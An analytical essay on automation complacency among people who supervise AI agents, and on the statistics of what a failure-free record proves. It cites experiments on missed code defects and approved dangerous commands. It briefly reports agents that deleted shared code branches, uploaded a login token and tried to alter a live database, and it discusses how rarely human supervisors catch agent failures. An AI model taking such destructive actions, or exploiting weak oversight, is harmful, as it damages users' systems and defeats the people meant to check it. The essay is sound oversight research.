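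A more informative rail case is from May 2015, when a team working near Doncaster had a near miss after lunch while walking back along a railway line without having trains stopped. They had done the same earlier that day without incident. The workers called this complacency. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose proposal Aerossurance discusses, would instead ask whether they had failed to perceive the risk or had perceived and accepted it. An employer could learn more about what to change from either answer than from the word "complacency".

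Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more technical objection in 2000. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the design of the system may be at fault. A person can't watch several displays at once, so even the best schedule for checking them will miss something. If other duties leave time for only one glance every 20 seconds, the person will miss half of the faults that are visible for 10 seconds. A missed fault is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than they should have.

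Parasuraman and Manzey's definition already includes such a standard. Parasuraman and colleagues reply to Dekker's group that complacency has measurable signs, including detection rates and eye movements, and that experiments can contradict predictions about it. Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic experiment supports this reply, since it did not find the effect and so contradicted a prediction about complacency.

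Agreeing on the standard is harder. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate one by assigning a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. Surprisingly, the best schedule in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, although one would expect more reliable automation to need less checking. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the usual picture of growing complacency. If missed faults were judged more or less serious, the ideal would change, and so might the verdict on the same people.

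The word "complacent" seems defensible for an experiment with a stated standard, but it is much harder to defend in an accident report that names no standard. A manager who expects one person to approve 300 agent-written patches a day has decided how closely that person can look at each one, and calling the person complacent afterwards would hide that decision.

### Which explanations need a consistent agent?

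Two agents could each make a serious error in one task out of a hundred, month after month, even if one handles similar tasks the same way every time and the other handles them differently on each run. The explanations lead to different predictions about which agent a supervisor would watch less closely.

| Explanation | What it needs | Less attention to the repetitive agent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Other work** | Competing tasks and rare failures | No |
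| **Fixed first impression** | A steady success rate | No, because both rates are steady |
| **Long sessions** | A long period of watching | Only if repetition is more boring |
| **Expecting to find nothing** | Rare failures | No |
| **Learning from experience** | Rare failures and few cases | No |
| **Trust** | Predictable behaviour | Yes |

Trust is the only explanation that clearly distinguishes the two agents, and it is only weakly linked to monitoring. So making an agent's behaviour more varied would probably do little to keep its supervisor alert, as long as its failures stayed rare.

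Repetition could sometimes help supervisors. Someone who knows an agent's routine should spot departures from it more easily, which means higher sensitivity in signal detection theory. But knowing the routine would not help them find an error the agent makes every time.

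## Do people who supervise AI agents miss rare failures?

People who supervise AI agents miss many failures, including some that are easy to see. In two experiments from 2026, programmers failed to fix 61 per cent of the silent defects in an agent's code, and paid testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands. Neither experiment compared rare failures with common ones, so the effect of rarity is less certain.

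### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' bills or tidying a timetable of classes. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write a function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

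The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. The code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect that passed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Each participant did one task of each kind in each half of the session, and the order varied between participants.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 per cent). They noticed four others but failed to repair them. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when a defect remained as when they had fixed it.

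In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond what the study required, but much of that checking could not have exposed the defect.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
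| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Nine of the 12 people who had the defect in the billing task fixed it. In the timetable task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one person in 12 fixed that. The overall figure of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Participants' average confidence was similar on the two tasks, at 4.5 for billing and 4.1 for the timetable.

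Programming skill helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, although only seven participants were advanced and only six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This agrees with the older finding that practice does not cure complacency, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

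The researchers also looked for outward signs of good supervision. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, no doubt partly because repairs take time. They spent 62 per cent of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged supervisors by how busy they looked on screen might therefore pick the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate good supervision.

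Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed. However, comparing one person's rating with another's was not very informative, because people used the scale differently.

Failures were common in this experiment. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one, so participants had good reason to expect them. The results show that silent failures are hard to find even when they are common. People who search for rare targets come to expect nothing, and if supervisors do the same, they would probably find even fewer silent failures.

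### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make a supervisor more careful for a while. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Taken at face value, these results mean that a single success was enough to end the extra care.

This comparison calls for caution because the 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 from only six. The difference was just significant (p = 0.046), and one more fixed defect in the smaller group would probably have made it non-significant. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but their measure of difficulty came from the same few people.

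Results from the other participants give a further reason for doubt. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same half of the session, people fixed it in 14 of 36 cases, or 39 per cent. If a visible failure sharpened attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should rise above 39 per cent and then fall back to about that level. It was 50 per cent straight after the failure, but only 9 per cent one task later. Most of the contrast comes from the 9 per cent figure, and fading alertness does not explain why those six people did so much worse than people who had not yet met a visible failure in that half. The correct task may have reassured them, or they may have been unlucky or less skilled. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

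The improvement between the two halves of the session is based on more data. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants still made extra checks in just over 90 per cent of cases, but they recognised the defect in 54 per cent, up from 31. Their average confidence hardly changed. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions", which people are less likely to do at work. Practice may also have helped, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of feedback because every group saw its results before the second half.

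When supervisors discover that they approved faulty work, they learn that their own checking failed. Seeing an error that the checks already caught may instead suggest to them that the checks are working. Outside a laboratory, supervisors seldom find out quickly, if at all, that they approved faulty work.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Most requests are routine, but some actions could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases at the company in which an agent deleted branches of code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

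Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment to find out how well people catch such requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command existed only as text, so approving it did no harm.

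Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. As in the flight simulation with a single failure, each person had one chance to catch one error, and people did worse when the error came late.

Even near the start, about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command, so a long run of harmless requests cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may have formed the habit of approving requests in other work, and others may not have understood the command. Repeating the experiment with many dangerous requests would show how much their rarity mattered, but Anthropic did not do this.

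At least three things could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. Testers may have grown tired, got into the habit of clicking, or concluded from 50 harmless requests that the next would be harmless too. All three grow as a session goes on. A rest after 40 requests would help separate them, because it should relieve tiredness without changing what the tester has learned about the requests.

The groups being compared may also have contained different kinds of people. Someone who approves requests without reading them gets through more of them, so such people may have been overrepresented among the testers who had seen 50 or more. The article does not give the number of testers in each group or explain how the research company chose when the dangerous command would appear. This problem could be serious if the command appeared at a random time rather than after a random number of requests.

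The article also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless requests. Without that figure, we can't tell whether testers who refused a dangerous command recognised the danger or just refused a request now and then. Real users of Claude Code refuse 3 per cent of all requests. If the testers were similar, those who had seen 50 requests were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one.

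Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low score for people made one of its own decisions look better. The article defends the company's choice to replace permission requests, for most users, with an automated reviewer, which stopped far more of the same commands than the testers did. This does not make the count of 143 wrong, but an independent group might have chosen other testers, other commands or a setting with more at stake.

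The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do lasting damage. Both would make them less careful than a programmer with access to a company's live systems. But they knew someone was watching, which tends to make people more careful. The true rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent, though it would have to be several times higher for individual approval to be a strong safeguard.

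### What users approve at work

Data from ordinary use avoid an artificial setting, but they rarely show which requests were dangerous. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 per cent it reported in an earlier engineering article. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

An approval rate can't show by itself whether supervisors miss rare failures. Suppose two requests in a thousand are dangerous. A user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.8 per cent, and a user who approved everything without reading it would approve 100 per cent. That difference of 0.2 percentage points would be much smaller than the differences between users with stricter or looser preferences about how the agent works.

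Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, a much higher rate than for single commands. The same people can evidently say no to an agent, so politeness or general trust does not fully explain why they refuse so few commands. But users may reject a plan without having caught an error, because they prefer another approach, want something smaller or forgot to mention a requirement. Plans also appear less often than requests to run commands, and each one determines more of the work.

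According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users may still supervise the agent in other ways, but they don't read each command before it runs.

Experienced users let agents act without asking for approval more often, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until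 it stops.

### Less care or better-placed care?

These figures could mean that experienced users have become complacent after many successes, or that they have learned that reading every command is a poor use of their attention.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce more material than anyone can review and then ask the user to approve it step by step, which leads to "approval fatigue". Experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. The paper also argues that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and some of the evidence on lost skills concerns tasks like essay writing, which are quite different from supervising an agent.

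Some users describe the same process themselves. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly used AI. One said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. But several said they chose to check less when little was at stake, which is arguably not a lapse.

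Anthropic prefers the second reading. People who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse, while people who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in. A rise in both automatic approval and interruptions would therefore be consistent with people moving from the first method to the second. The company argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action could add work without adding safety.

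The interruptions are limited evidence that users watch for errors, because only some of them involve noticing one. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed their mind about the task. Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups, so the boundaries between them are uncertain.

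Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead. Suppose a new user's turns contain ten actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. At interruption rates of 5 and 9 per cent of turns, the new user would stop the agent once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333. The experienced user would interrupt a larger share of turns but intervene less often per action. Anthropic does not report interruptions per action.

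Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways too. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or caught it in a bad mistake may have left long before reaching that many. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's settings steer new users towards approving each step.

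Its data on other companies' agents can also be read both ways. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of the most complex. It would be worrying if supervisors withdrew where mistakes are most likely, but approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and a person who checks the finished work may not appear in the data. Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a few months while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so people may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

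None of these figures includes a count of uncaught failures. Without that count, nobody can calculate a detection rate or tell whether experienced users miss more failures than beginners do.

The experiment with the testers suggests that users lose less protection than one might think when they stop approving individual commands. If a person would catch only 14 per cent of dangerous commands, or 5 per cent late in a session, that safeguard was already weak. Reviewing plans carefully may well be more useful, but it protects the user only as far as the agent follows the plan. Interrupting the agent works only if the user is quick enough, and a database may be deleted before anyone can stop it. Users can therefore direct their attention better and still catch very few of the occasional destructive commands in the middle of a long task.

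### When an AI's answers agree

None of this evidence concerns consistency between runs. The closest research is about whether people rely more on an AI whose answers agree with one another, and most of it uses chatbots that answer a question once or a few times.

In one early experiment, 252 people read one, two or three passages of AI-generated text about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers asked each person for their own answer beforehand, so they could see who switched to the AI's.

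| What people read | People who had first given a different answer | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One passage** | 15 | 14 |
| **Two or three passages that agreed** | 42 | 40 |
| **Three passages, two against one** | 54 | 38 |

People were less willing to follow the AI when its passages conflicted, and they also rated it as less capable. Agreement between passages didn't visibly make people more willing to follow it, because nearly everyone already followed a single passage. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and then read only wrong passages, 18 changed their answer. Some may have been reporting what the text said rather than what they believed, since the final question was part of a reading test.

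Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 students one answer from GPT-4 and sets of ten answers to the same question. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, some students treated agreement as a sign of accuracy. One found the ten answers alike and said this made the system seem "pretty reliable", and another said frequent disagreement would lower their trust. But the second student also took the variety of the answers as a sign of how much the model knew.

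In one of the study's examples, a student who went with the majority answer would have been wrong. The puzzle asks which of three women has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, the youngest in her family, but eight of the ten responses began by naming Keira, the oldest in hers. Several of those eight did contradict themselves a sentence or two later.

People do react to contradictions like these, but they often accept the wrong answer anyway. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult questions each and showed them answers from an invented AI called Theta. When Theta was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 83 per cent of the time if its explanation was consistent and 70 per cent of the time if the explanation contradicted itself. In one contradictory explanation, Theta claimed that more than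 two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half.

The inconsistency here was within individual answers. The researchers did not create it deliberately but found it in three of the 12 wrong explanations that language models had produced for the study. Those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons, so the 13-point drop may not be due entirely to the contradictions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a later experiment with an AI also called Theta, found a similar dependence on the AI. Participants got 67 per cent of questions right when Theta was correct and 25 per cent when it was wrong.

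Together these experiments give fair evidence that people rely less on an AI's answers when they see disagreement. They don't show whether people watch a consistent agent less closely, because participants judged answers placed in front of them and didn't have to keep looking for a failure over dozens of tasks. A supervisor also normally sees only one run of each task, and so would not see the disagreement that made participants more careful.

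No published experiment appears to have varied how consistently an agent behaves from run to run and then measured how many of its failures people catch. Such a study would need a consistent and an inconsistent agent with the same success rate and equally visible errors. For now, the claim that an agent's consistency makes its supervisor less watchful is inferred from research on trust and from the flight simulations.

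## What does a record without failures prove?

A record without failures puts an upper limit on how often an agent fails, and the limit falls as the record grows. If failures are rare, only a very long record brings the limit down to a reassuring level. The limit holds only if the tasks were independent, someone would have noticed any failure, and future tasks resemble past ones.

### The rule of three

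Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing on each task, and its tasks are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has an 82 per cent chance of completing 200 tasks without a failure. If it does, a supervisor who has seen only those 200 tasks has little basis for telling it apart from an agent that never fails.

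| True failure rate | Chance of 200 clean tasks | 1,000 clean tasks | 3,000 clean tasks | 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 13% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 82% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 98% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

To get an upper limit from a clean record, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a record of that length would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

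p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on p, and the approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients.

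After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 0.3 per cent. An agent that failed at that rate would fail about 30 times in its next 10,000 tasks. The agent's actual failure rate may be far lower, since the bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not an estimate of the actual rate.

A clean record is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety tests, in which researchers send a model several hundred prompts and count the harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight test sets Kaur examined are at least that long. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the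 longest set.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

### What the supervisor already believed

The rule of three ignores everything except the record. A Bayesian calculation also includes what someone believed beforehand, which is called the prior. For a failure rate, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures and b successes. After n clean tasks it becomes Beta(a, b + n), and

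expected failure rate = a / (a + b + n)

A supervisor who considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would start with a Beta(1, 1) prior. After 1,000 clean tasks, they should expect a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper bound almost identical to the one from the rule of three. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). For a record of 1,000 clean tasks, that is 50 per cent for another 1,000 and 9 per cent for another 10,000.

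Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same even odds for software that runs continuously. If an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge sees a program run for some period without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run at least that long again before its first failure.

Few people start with so little knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the rate of such reactions. But the old dye caused a reaction in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and a doctor might reasonably have expected the new one to be similar. A prior based on that expectation lowers the bound to 0.11 per cent.

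The lower figure depends on the assumption that the two dyes are similar. Suppose a company is so confident in a new agent that its prior is equivalent to 9,000 clean tasks, or Beta(1, 9,000). Its bound on the failure rate is 0.033 per cent before the agent does any work and 0.030 per cent after 1,000 clean tasks. The record has barely changed the bound, so the company needs good grounds for its initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about safety-critical software, arguing that anyone who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it at the start.

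Assuming the highest failure rate that fits the record can make people too sceptical of a positive result, as Winkler and colleagues show. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-positive rate was as high as the rule of three allowed, the chance that she had the disorder was only about 2 per cent. With the expected false-positive rate, it was 5 per cent. Similarly, if a monitoring tool had never raised a false alarm, a supervisor who assumed the highest false-alarm rate that fit its record would be too quick to dismiss its first real alarm.

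### Repeated runs of the same task

A team that wants a longer record may run its agent several times on each test task. But if the agent always does the same thing with the same task, every repeat gives the same result as the first run. Ten clean runs on each of 100 tasks then provide only 100 independent observations, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent, not the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 independent runs would give.

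Most agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Survey statisticians handle such cases with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. If each task has m runs,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of runs / design effect

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if a task's runs are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails.

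*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) measured this correlation by running agents with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research questions. The correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The table applies these values to ten runs without a failure on each of 100 tasks.

| Correlation between runs | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% bound on the failure rate |
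|---|---|---|---|
| **0** (independent) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| **0.304** (GPT-4o, hardest questions) | 3.7 | 268 | 1.1% |
| **0.774** (GPT-5, easiest questions) | 8.0 | 126 | 2.4% |
| **1** (fully consistent) | 10 | 100 | 3% |

The more consistent an agent is from run to run, the less evidence each repeated run adds. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o and had a higher correlation between runs at every level of difficulty, so repeating a task would reveal less about GPT-5.

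The two middle rows are approximate. Kaur points out that the design effect corrects the spread of an average and is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean record. Kaur recommends a model, the beta-binomial, in which each task has its own failure rate. With the same two correlations, it gives bounds of about 0.7 and 1.7 per cent. The team also can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because the results do not vary. It has to borrow a figure from other tests, and rare failures may be more or less repeatable than ordinary ones.

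Different tasks can overlap in the same way. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. Models tended to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong, so roughly 5,000 questions provided about as much evidence as 130 independent ones. An agent that has processed 1,000 invoices from the same 20 suppliers may likewise have been tested on far fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

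A team with a fixed budget should therefore test more tasks instead of running a few tasks many times. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if differences between tasks account for five times as much variation as differences between runs, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks.

### Failures that nobody noticed

A record shows only the failures that someone noticed. If a supervisor notices a share d of failures, the chance that a task produces a recorded failure is pd, not p. The rule of three therefore limits pd to 3/n, and the bound on the true failure rate is

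p ≤ 3 / (nd)

In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command. If a supervisor detected failures at that rate, 1,000 apparently clean tasks would put an upper bound of 2.2 per cent on the failure rate, which would allow 220 failures in the next 10,000 tasks. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39 per cent of silent defects, and that rate would lower the bound to 0.8 per cent. Neither detection rate transfers directly to other work. The same supervisor will also detect some kinds of failure more often than others, so a record can be strong evidence that an agent seldom crashes but weak evidence that it seldom misreads instructions.

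Repeated runs can partly make up for a low detection rate. Suppose an agent fails a task in all ten runs, and ten supervisors independently check one run each. If each has a 13.6 per cent chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one does is 77 per cent. For 100 tasks checked this way, the bound would be about 4 per cent. But if the error is hidden in such a way that when one check misses it, all ten do, the extra checks add nothing and the bound is about 22 per cent. One person who reads ten nearly identical reports is probably closer to the second case.

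Traffic statistics also miss failures that nobody reports. US drivers had 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles, but *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) cites an estimate of 382 once unreported crashes are included. Comparing a closely monitored self-driving car with the reported figure would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

The detection rate can also change while the record is being built. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and fails on ten of them. In the first month its supervisor catches five of the failures, so the agent's apparent success rate is 99.5 per cent. Encouraged, the supervisor checks less and catches two failures in the second month and one in the third. The apparent success rate has now risen to 99.9 per cent, which seems to justify even less checking, although the agent is no better than before.

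Supervisors may not notice this, since their confidence is a poor guide to how many failures they catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Experiments provide some evidence for each step of the loop, having found that people check less when automation is usually right and that unnoticed failures don't make them more careful. It is an inference that the steps reinforce each other over months of real work.

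A company can't calculate its detection rate from the record alone, because the record leaves out the failures that went undetected. Kaur recommends trying the test on a model known to have the flaw, which laboratories call a positive control. If the test usually misses the flaw there, a clean result on another model is little evidence that the other model lacks it. Kaur found that almost no AI developer publishes its detection rate.

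### When the work changes

Even a perfectly checked record describes only the tasks it contains. Suppose an agent completed 1,000 tasks without failure, of which 990 were invoices and ten were contracts. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent for all 1,000 tasks, but 26 per cent for contracts alone. If the agent's work shifts towards contracts, the first figure no longer applies.

More generally, Kaur points out that a failure might occur only on a kind of task that was almost absent from the past but will be common in the future. No number of clean results on other tasks would put an upper limit on how often that failure could happen. Safety tests do differ from everyday use. When Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, prompts in the same set were over three times as similar to each other as they were to the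 real messages. The test prompts may be closer to what an actual attacker would write, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

An update to the model raises the same question about the record. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make the program. They thought people could regain full confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. That seems too strict for most AI agents. A new version usually shares a good deal with the old one, so it is reasonable to give the old record some weight. But a company that replaces its agent's model every few months may never collect a long record for any one version.

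A good record can lead a supervisor to give an agent harder work. A supervisor who has seen an agent handle 500 small repairs may trust it with a database migration, even though the repairs are little evidence that it can do one. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers cannot test every case in advance, because people value agents for handling situations that nobody has listed.

The conclusion can also depend on what happens after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. In these tests, a clean record means that the agent never succeeded at any stage. In one example, a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The goal is to show, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 per cent.

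This record would be enough for up to 169 attempts in real use if every failed attempt sent the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent kept the stages it had already completed. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any stage in real use than it was in the test, which cannot be checked from the test itself.

### Proving very low failure rates

Engineers faced these limits long before AI agents, because some machines must almost never fail. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

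In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a very low failure rate. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would average 114 years.

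Testing faster than real time can shorten the wait. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. They add that someone also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is likely to be the main difficulty with AI agents, because a company can easily run thousands of copies of an agent at once but can't easily check thousands of reports.

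Finding and fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure more than tripled between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The testers found the most frequent faults first, and the remaining ones took longer to appear and contributed less to the overall failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

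Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a task. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

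Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to make the same comparison for injury rates. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

These calculations ignore everything that engineers know about a car besides its mileage. A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that this is unrealistic, since nobody builds a self-driving car without taking many precautions first. The contributor and colleagues redid the analysis to find how much confidence driving adds to what a developer already has. They still found strong claims hard to prove, and the result again depended heavily on the starting assumptions.

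According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that no single program needs such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had been tested.

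Most AI agents do not need to meet aviation standards, but even modest targets require a lot of evidence. To show that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 10,000, a company would need 30,000 independent tasks with no failures, and a supervisor who would notice any failure. If the supervisor noticed only 13.6 per cent of failures, the company would need about 220,000 tasks with no failures noticed.

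### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Searching for failures can be far more efficient than waiting for them. Kaur imagines an expert who can make a model misbehave in 90 per cent of attempts if it is dangerous and 10 per cent if it is safe. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. But if the expert succeeded as often with safe models as with dangerous ones, a failed attempt would provide no evidence.

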